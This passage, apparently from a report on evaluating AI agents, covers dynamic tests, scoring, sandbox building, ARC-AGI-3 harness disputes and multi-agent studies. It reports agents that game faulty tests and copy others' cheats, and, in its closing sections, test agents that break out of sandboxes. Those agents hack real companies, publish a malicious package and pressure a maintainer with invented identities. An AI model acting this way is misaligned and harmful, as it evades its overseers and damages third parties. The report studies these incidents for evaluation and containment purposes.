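In the most demanding kind of dynamic test, another party adapts over many rounds. The tester gives this party a memory of earlier encounters, or retrains it between rounds, and measures how the agent's results change over time. Attackers can also learn this way, which matters for red-teaming.

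Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that fixed benchmarks miss this because they neither respond when a system improves nor act strategically against it. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In a fixed test, these probabilities are the same whatever policy π the agent follows. Once other parties observe the agent and adapt, the probabilities also depend on the policy, written P_π(s′ | s, a). Results from before they adapt can then be a poor guide to results afterwards.

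Suppose the phone assistant negotiates with a customer's old provider, which charges £25 a month, when the best rival offer is £15. At first the provider offers £14 to keep the customer. After a few hundred negotiations, it has learned that the assistant accepts anything up to £17, so it always offers £17. The monthly saving falls from £11 to £8 although the assistant has not changed, and a test in which the provider always offered £14 would still show a saving of £11.

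Trivedi and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure the size of the effect for current agents. They accept that it may be small for weak systems. Scale probably matters too, since many providers would study an assistant with a million customers but none would study one with 50. Learning counterparts are also hard to validate, because a simulated provider may learn faster than a real one or find tricks that a real one would never use. Reporting the result for each round is more informative than reporting an average, which depends heavily on when the test stops.

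### Scoring a run

When an agent can complete a task in many ways, the tester needs rules for which runs count as successes. One option is to compare the final database with the required state: one active contract that meets the customer's needs, the old number transferred and one cancellation fee paid. The check should also cover what must stay unchanged, such as the customer's broadband contract. Checking the final state takes little effort and allows any route to the goal, but it misses harm during the run, such as the customer being without a working phone for a few hours.

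Checking the path means examining the record of the agent's actions. A strict check requires the same steps as a reference solution, so it fails agents that find another good route. A few rules about order and forbidden actions usually work better, such as one against cancelling before the new contract is confirmed.

Some questions, such as whether the assistant explained a price increase clearly, require someone to read the messages. Testers often give this job to a language model with written criteria. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a program to flag submissions in which coding agents might have cheated. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others, without knowing which condition each agent had been in. In the first experiment, 22% of the flags were wrong. After Vaid revised the program, fewer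 than 1% of the flags were wrong in the next six experiments.

Giving a grader information about the outcome can distort its results. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a model read transcripts of agents building a medical classifier and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The grader had already been given the number of cases of illness the classifier missed. Its instructions required a verbatim quotation for every positive answer, which helps, but information about a bad outcome may still affect how a grader judges an ambiguous passage.

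### An offer that expires and a user who changes their mind

A customer pays £25 a month and asks the assistant for a contract under £20 with at least 20 GB of data and the same phone number. Three offers qualify:

- Offer A costs £14 a month, with a minimum term of 12 months.
- Offer B costs £16 a month, with a minimum term of 24 months.
- Offer C costs £17 a month, and the customer can leave at any time.

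The tester programs two events. Offer A expires after the assistant opens its page but before it can order. When the assistant next writes to the simulated customer, the customer replies that they may move abroad in the spring and no longer want a minimum term. If the assistant orders B without writing first, the customer sends this message as soon as the order goes through, and the provider allows withdrawal within 14 days.

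Both triggers depend on what the assistant does. If A expired after ten minutes instead, a fast assistant could order it in time and avoid the problem. A time limit would be right for testing whether the assistant is quick enough, but the testers would then be measuring speed as well as judgment.

At the end, C should be active with the customer's old number, the old contract should have ended after C's confirmation, and the customer should owe nothing for A or B. Different scoring methods catch different mistakes:

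| What the assistant does | Final state | Path | Model reading the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that A has expired, learns about the move, orders C, waits for confirmation and cancels the old contract | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same but cancels the old contract an hour before C's confirmation | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Orders C correctly but tells the customer that it costs £14 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
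| Orders B without asking, withdraws after the customer's message and then orders C | Pass | Depends on the rules | Pass |

How to judge the last row depends on whether the assistant was allowed to order without approval. If the customer's first message let it order anything that met the conditions, B was a reasonable choice at the time and the withdrawal corrected it. If the company requires approval for every order, the assistant broke a rule even though the customer lost nothing. The planner should decide which rule applies before seeing any transcripts.

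To find out which event causes failures, the testers should also run the task with neither event and with each alone. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 94 of 100 runs with neither event, 88 with only the expiry and 85 with only the change of mind. If each event reduced success by the same proportion regardless of the other, the assistant would succeed in about 80 of 100 runs with both (94 × 88/94 × 85/94). If it succeeds in only 61, the combination causes additional failures. The transcripts might show that the assistant restarts its search after the second event and drops the requirement to keep the phone number.

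### Comparing results when the test changes

The main drawback of a dynamic evaluation is that its scores are harder to compare. Suppose the June version of the assistant scored 80% on June's tasks and the December version scored 84% on December's. The assistant may have improved, or the tasks may have become easier.

Running both versions on the December tasks on the same day helps to separate these explanations. If the June version now scores 74%, the new version is ten points better, rather than four. A fixed core of tasks, repeated unchanged in every test, can help explain why the old version's score fell. If the June version still scores 80% on the core, the new tasks are probably harder. If its core score also drops to 74%, something else has changed, such as the model that plays the customer or the one that grades the transcripts. The core becomes more important once a provider retires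 the old model, because nobody can then rerun the old version. It also becomes less trustworthy if developers train on its tasks.

Random seeds make tasks repeatable, because a program that starts from the same seed produces the same sequence of random choices. If everything draws from one sequence, an agent that loads an extra page uses up a random number and changes every later random event. Using separate seeds for prices, delays and the simulated customer's behaviour prevents this. Even then, two agents that say different things to the customer will get different replies.

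Giving both versions the same seeds also reduces the number of runs needed for a comparison. With 300 scenarios per version and success rates of 80% and 84%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.1 percentage points if the versions get different scenarios. If they get the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the margin shrinks to about 3.9 points, which is just small enough to detect the four-point difference. Getting that margin with different scenarios would take nearly 750 runs of each version.

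Testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seeds before a test and the seeds themselves afterwards. This keeps developers from using the seeds to rehearse the test, and lets anyone check that the testers did not choose convenient scenarios after seeing the results.

### What happened to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to act to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, scores agents on how many actions they need compared with people. It tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This leaves out people who gave up, so the baseline is probably somewhat better than a typical person's performance. The games respond to the agent, but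 their rules are deterministic and no other party learns from the agent's actions.

The benchmark stayed hard for only a few months. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March 2026, when people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. The paper called it the only general test of agentic intelligence that AI had not yet saturated. In early results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

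Much smaller systems also caught up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. The competition has its own rules and limits, so this score does not show that the agent is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does show that making a test interactive does little to keep scores low for long.

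ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. But with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With it, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

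In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The model had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

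Both positions are reasonable, because a standard harness suits comparisons between models, while the adapted one is closer to what customers get if their product uses the provider's features. The choice of harness can also affect what customers buy. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, but at least 96.7% at every setting on the adapted one. A customer whose product uses those features would therefore gain little from paying for maximum effort.

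Mixing scores from the two harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column without naming the harness, which suggests a roughly 13-fold increase in two months. On the standard harness, the score rose about eightfold, to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right about the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but its headline overstates the harness's role, since the model also improved greatly on the standard harness, which had not changed.

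### When other agents are the environment

In a shared workspace, each agent's actions change the conditions for the others. Three studies from 2026 compared agents working alone with agents that could see or had to work with other agents. In all three, good behaviour by a single agent often failed to predict what happened in a group.

Vaid studied whether cheating spreads. In 17 preregistered experiments, agents received programming problems in which one visible test contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

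Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, while team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when they didn't. A harmless-looking remark about grading could therefore change an evaluation's result considerably.

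Seeing another agent's cheat accepted had an even stronger effect. Vaid put between zero and three accepted cheats into the record. With one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A plausible reason is that the agents could still see a working method in the rejected code.

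Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned after the first round. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

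Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold elsewhere, because in another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates do not carry over directly to other work.

Agents can also do worse together without copying anything. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, when treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

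No program could meet both goals, so the test measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, or half of those with sepsis.

The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than for a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one team task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will do well on another.

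Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 3.9 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Trying to fix the harm accounted for most of that drop. These behaviours were not assigned at random, and the grader that recorded them had access to the outcome, so the 84% reduction is an uncertain estimate of their causal effect. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

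The experiments that varied team structure provide better support, because the researchers chose the structure themselves. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 31.8 points. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

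In those teams, every agent worked towards the same goals. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user, which is closer to what happens when several customers have their own assistants. They compared two setups, a team of such agents and a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four environments. They are turning 74 of these scenarios, from three of the environments, into a benchmark called MAMUBench.

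In one MAMUBench environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of computing jobs to run overnight. The jobs share a budget too small to finish them all. In one four-user example, they need 288 million tokens, the units of text that models process, and the budget is 100 million. The agents can start, stop and resize jobs and message one another. At the end, a program divides the total value of the finished jobs by the highest total that any plan could have achieved. The agents never see the jobs' values and have to infer priorities from what their users tell them about deadlines and consequences.

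Teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without them, while a coordinator using the same model reached 64%. Agents in larger teams were also more passive. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of 4 to 25% in teams of 16.

Direct messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without it succeeded with 81.0% of patients, compared with 69.5% for teams with it. The agents there also shared patient notes and a calendar, so they had another way to pass on information.

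In a third environment, personal assistants arrange group meals and trips. One user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the test checks whether the final order respects it. The request reached the agent responsible for ordering in 94–99% of team runs, but that agent had read it before placing the order in only 47–67%.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a remedy by repeating runs that had failed. When they blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded. When they reran them without the block, 45.5% succeeded, so the block accounts for about 28 percentage points of the improvement. Testers who rerun only their failures and leave out this comparison will overestimate the effect of almost any remedy.

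Such tests are expensive. Running the 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and repeating each 20 times, as the study did by default, would take about 68 billion. A company with a phone assistant could start much smaller, with a simulated family of four that shares one data allowance. Each family member would have a separate assistant in half of the runs, and all four would share one in the other half. The company would then count how often someone ends up with a contract they had asked to avoid.

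## Building a sandbox that resembles the agent's workplace

All of these tests need a place where the agent can act. The phone assistant needs a comparison site, several providers, a bank and an inbox, and it must be able to order, cancel and pay without affecting anyone's real contract. Testers can imitate these systems easily if the agent only reads from them. Once the agent changes something, the simulated systems' later replies have to reflect the change, and building that takes most of the work.

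| Stand-in | Cost | Fidelity | Repeatability | Errors it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned tool replies | Hours of work | Exact for recorded calls only | Complete | Wrong or missing replies when the agent takes a new route |
| Recorded web pages | Hours to days | Real text and layout from one day | Nearly complete | Searches and forms that do not work |
| Tools imitated by a language model | Little building, but a model call for every reply | Plausible replies to almost any call | Low | Invented or contradictory facts |
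| Working copies of sites and software | Weeks to years | High for the functions that the builders copied | High after a proper reset | Missing functions and too few faults |
| Shadow mode | A live service and staff to run it | Real inputs without real consequences | None | No true reply after a blocked action |

### Canned replies and recorded pages

A harness that uses canned replies answers each tool call with a stored response. A tester can save the replies to the 20 tool calls in one successful switch and play them back to every new version of the assistant.

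Replaying recorded tool replies in a fixed order fails when an agent makes its calls in a different order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts looking up a policy before a submission instead of after it. Either order is fine, but the agent receives the wrong document and fails the test. Matching each reply to the tool and its inputs solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the agent makes a call that nobody recorded, such as opening an offer that the earlier version of the agent ignored.

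Recorded web pages have the same gap. They preserve a real site's wording, clutter and advertising, which are tedious to invent. But a search with a new filter needs a page that nobody saved, and a saved order form has no server to process the order. Testers can use recorded pages to check whether the assistant finds and compares offers, but not whether it orders or cancels properly.

Recordings are well suited to isolating the effect of a new model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model receives the tool results from an old investigation and the tester checks whether it reaches the same conclusion. But the new model cannot look up anything the old model didn't. A live rerun allows new lookups, but the systems being queried have changed since the original investigation, so a different answer may be correct.

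Old records also leave out work that never reached the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives as examples tasks that operators diverted by hand and work they rejected before it entered the queue. If a phone company's staff always handled family plans themselves, a test built from the assistant's past cases will contain none.

### Tools imitated by a language model

A second language model can simulate a tool by reading each call the agent makes and writing a reply. *Gecko* (2026) does this partly to avoid the fees, rate limits and side effects of real services. It checks the call's format, then gives the model the call, the tool's specification and an estimate of the task's current state, so that new replies are consistent with earlier ones.

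Simulating an agent's workplace can be very cheap. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free model with 8 billion parameters to simulate both the tools and the user. The simulation is meant for training agents, and the paper argues that a simulated weather service need not report the actual weather as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool and read the reply.

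A test needs a more accurate sandbox. If the simulated tools give a wrong reply to 1% of calls, about 18% of runs of a 20-call switch will contain at least one. For example, a simulated provider might confirm an order and later deny that it exists, and the grader could then blame the assistant for ordering twice. That is too much noise to check whether the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 switches.

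The errors are also likely to be worst in the tests that matter most, where many updates depend on one another. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can replace real tools, cites earlier work in which models predicted programs' results less accurately as the number of interdependent updates grew.

Testers can compare simulated replies with real ones, but some differences are harmless. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) grades session-specific data only on whether the format is valid and the value is reasonable, because the simulator cannot see the real system's state. In the phone assistant's sandbox, the simulator can make up order numbers but not prices. A sensible compromise is to have an ordinary program keep track of prices, contracts and balances, and to use a language model only for free text, such as a provider's chat messages.

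### Working copies

A working copy has its own pages, server program and database. Testers usually run it in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Containers start faster and use less memory, while virtual machines can reproduce a full desktop and generally isolate the agent from the host computer better.

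*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming platform with more than 50 sandbox copies of software, including PayPal, Slack and Google's office software. Testers can start each copy from any saved state, replay a run with the same results and run many copies in parallel. A program then checks the final state, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through.

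The project took over 16,000 expert hours across 20 months and $120,000 in API credits. These totals include creating a benchmark of 6,682 tasks, so the copies alone took less. Even if all the hours had gone into the copies, each would have taken roughly 320 hours on average, or eight working weeks.

A company may already have a copy of its own service, called a staging version, where engineers test changes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks running frontier models on a staging version of its research platform. The models helped find several faults, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. A simplified imitation would probably not have contained these faults. But the company behind the phone assistant has no staging version of the comparison site or of its competitors' systems, so it must build those copies itself.

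### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works on real inputs while the harness blocks its actions from taking effect. For example, when a customer asks for a cheaper contract, an employee handles the request and the harness records what the agent would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulator tests and before a canary release, in which the new system acts on a small share of real cases.

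Shadow mode gives testers real requests in their real proportions, including kinds that nobody thought to simulate. But the test is realistic only until the harness first blocks one of the assistant's actions. If the assistant places an order and the harness returns an error, the run diverges from what would have happened in real use. If the harness returns an invented confirmation, the rest of the run is simulated. The test can therefore show which contract the assistant would order, but not whether it would wait for the provider's confirmation before cancelling the old one.

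Testers also have to check that reading information has no harmful side effects. Opening an e-mail may mark it as read, and logging in to an account may send the customer a security code.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared sandbox testing with shadow running on upgrades to simulated robots and other embodied agents. The sandbox caught 60% of the detected regressions, and shadow running caught the other 40%. The sandbox caught every case in which an upgrade made the agent worse at recovering from errors, but it missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. These percentages exclude regressions that both methods missed, and the split may differ for agents that work with websites.

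### Building the phone assistant's sandbox

The builders first list every tool in the assistant's harness and record what each one reads and changes. The list might include tools to search for offers, open a page, place an order, check an order, cancel a contract, make a payment, read and send e-mail, and message the customer. They take the list directly from the harness so that they don't miss recently added tools.

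Next, they copy how each tool behaves, including when it fails. Documentation is a poor guide to this behaviour. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, half of them failures. Before each comparison, the researchers set the simulator to the state the real app had been in, so that a missing user account would not be mistaken for faulty logic in the simulator. Simulators built from observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on two measures of textual similarity as those built from documentation alone.

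The frequency of faults matters too. If a provider's site times out on 2% of requests, about a third of 20-call switches will include at least one timeout. A copy that never times out leaves those cases untested. The worst case is an order that goes through but whose reply is lost, because an assistant that retries may buy two contracts. If the real provider accepts duplicate orders, the copy should too.

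The accounts then need plausible data. An inbox with only three messages, all about the phone contract, makes the search too easy and may help the model detect that it is in a test. A better inbox has years of receipts and newsletters, plus an old message from the provider with an outdated price. The builders should invent the customers but use real statistics to decide how many have unpaid bills, family plans or unusual notice periods.

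When the data is ready, the builders save a snapshot that every run will start from. It has to include the databases, files, browser cookies, queued e-mails, simulated clock and the assistant's memory. After each run they restore the snapshot. If an order is left over from the previous run, the assistant may find an active contract that it did not order in the current run, and the runs are no longer independent. The builders can check the restored state simply by comparing its hash with that of the original.

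The sandbox should log every change with its simulated time, the old and new values, and the tool call that caused it, so that the grader can check the assistant's steps as well as the final state. The assistant must not be able to edit this log.

Before testing any agent, the builders confirm that the task has a solution. They write a script that completes the switch from the saved state, using only the assistant's tools, permissions and time limit, and check that the grader passes it. The grader should also fail a script that does nothing and one that cancels too early. If a program generates the tasks, it should run these checks on each one. If 4% of tasks are impossible because no offer meets the customer's conditions, an assistant that solves 90% of the possible tasks will score only 86.4%, because the impossible tasks will be counted as its mistakes.

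A sandbox can pass this check and still be unrealistic. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots, so it recommends using a canary release to confirm any improvement found in simulation. For example, if the builders wrongly believe that providers confirm orders at once, the copied site, the grader and the reference script will all contain that mistake, and the check will still pass.

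### Why state is the hard part

State is everything a system retains from one call to the next. Even ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the order is active or the fee has gone through, allow 1,024 combinations. Nobody can record suitable replies for every combination, so a program has to compute each reply from the current state.

The tools also depend on one another. When the assistant orders a contract, the provider's database should show a pending order, the bank account a pending payment and the inbox a confirmation message, and the old provider should receive a request to transfer the number. If four people build these copies separately, the copies can easily end up with different prices or customer addresses. One shared database, or one program that passes each event to every copy, reduces this risk.

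Logins also add state. Real sessions expire, and a bank may send a security code before it accepts a payment. Testers often keep the agent logged in to save effort, but then they cannot see whether it asks the customer for the code properly or gives up halfway. A session saved in a snapshot can also expire before somebody restores it, and every run from that snapshot will then fail at the same step.

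Some consequences take days to appear. An order may take two days to be confirmed, and a customer may have 14 days to withdraw. A simulated clock lets testers skip the wait, but every copied service has to use it. If the provider's clock moves forward two days and the mail server's does not, the confirmation email will be dated earlier than the assistant expects. The harness also has to let the assistant wait, or a sensible decision to check again on Thursday will look like an unfinished task.

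Payments pass through several stages, and a bank can decline, reverse or refund them. If the sandbox completes every payment immediately, testers would never see an assistant pay twice because the first payment still appears as pending.

Actions that the customer could not undo in reality need the most care. Testers can undo everything by restoring the snapshot, but the assistant should not be able to. If the old provider would give the customer's number to somebody else after a cancellation, the copied site should not have a button that restores the number. Programmers might add one because it is simple to build, and the test would then make a serious mistake look easy to fix.

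### AISI's simulated company

AISI also builds cyber ranges, far more elaborate sandboxes that simulate networks for testing agents on security tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute had previously adapted public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and had little defensive monitoring. The institute's own ranges use several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

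AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Designing, building and securing it took five months.

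AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these, a small and poorly defended network, in April 2026. The Zero Energy range had stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth ended because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

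Leaving out a planted route makes a range more realistic, but it also removes the obvious reference solution. If every model had failed, the designers might not have known whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. The Astra runs showed that the task was possible on the network as AISI set it up, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative.

A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can reach their goal from such a foothold, but weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.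 Builders can catch this kind of error with a script that tries to reach every system from the agent's starting position and compares the ones it reaches with the intended list.

The network also relied on automatic security controls, with no team watching for intruders or responding to them. The Decoder had reported after the April test that AISI planned future evaluations in hardened networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy provided the hardening but not the human response. Its results do not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after somebody noticed them or do real damage on a live network. Adding human defenders would make the range more realistic but its tests harder to repeat, because people get tired and learn from earlier runs.

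Other simplifications could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, and AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence, but only for Zero Energy. All the runs used the same network, so they amount to a sample of one company network and provide little evidence about others.

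According to Thesis9, AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That reading is reasonable for the models' abilities, because more time or a better harness could reveal more, but not for their success rate against real companies, which active defenders might reduce considerably. Even with these limits, the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating. One criterion for that rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

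### Paying for long parallel runs

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the newer model's median, twelve runs would take about 185 hours and cost about $2,000. AISI tested that model from November 10 to 13, so it must have run several copies of the network at once. Model usage probably cost little compared with five months of building.

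Short tasks allow many more runs. If one phone switch takes ten minutes and $0.40 of model usage, 3,000 switches cost $1,200 and take 500 hours, or ten hours on 50 parallel copies. The simulated customer and the model that grades the messages cost extra. At $168 a run, 3,000 runs of a long task would cost $504,000, so tests of long tasks usually have few runs and can't rule out rare failures.

Running copies in parallel can change the results. If 50 copies share one overloaded server, pages load slowly and the assistant runs into timeouts that wouldn't occur with a single copy. Testers can check for this by running the reference script on one copy, then on all 50, and comparing the delays.

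A spending limit can also make an agent look less capable. AISI has found that raising the usual compute limits changes which tasks agents can solve, and Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testers should therefore report the limit with the score and separately count the runs that reached it.

AISI's open-source tool optstop saves money by continuing tests where the results are uncertain and stopping them where the estimates are precise or stable enough. For the phone assistant, that could mean fewer runs on simple tariffs and more on late confirmations. The testers should set the stopping rule and the release rule in advance.

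## Keeping a test agent away from real systems and people

Containment means the measures that keep an agent's actions inside the sandbox, such as a network that blocks outside addresses or a monitor that stops a run. In 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that agents under test had acted on real systems. Many of these agents did not have to break out of the sandbox, because the testers had left an internet connection open, deliberately or by mistake.

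### An open connection at AISI

In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in a total of 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. The agents could still reach the open internet, because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have the same access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

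On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between July 25 and 28. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that some attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

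Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, over nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The pooled rate of 8% is less than half the rate for Mythos 5 and nearly three times the rate for Sol, and it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run the five other models twice as often, again without incident, the pooled rate would have fallen to 6% without any change in how the agents behaved. The difference matters for planning because ten runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action at the pooled rate, compared with 90% at the rate for Mythos 5.

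The separate rates are also uncertain. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Even if they had been independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 36%. The five other models may not be safer. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 28%. The number of actions is an even worse measure of frequency, because one agent took most of the 19 in one long effort.

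### A connection that nobody knew about

A week before AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and had then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that an agent entered another outside system because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

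The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth on September 9. The four incidents involved seven runs, all of them capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

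In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the simulated target, found the real company and broke into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company was real, though later reruns suggested that stopping was partly luck. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

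Anthropic says that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the instructions for the exercise with the shared name included the target's internal addresses. Both can be true, because giving an agent its target's addresses does not tell it which other systems are off limits. Irregular had checked the invented name before using it but missed the real website, which was not widely known. It also reports that models from several of its customers attacked that site during the same exercise.

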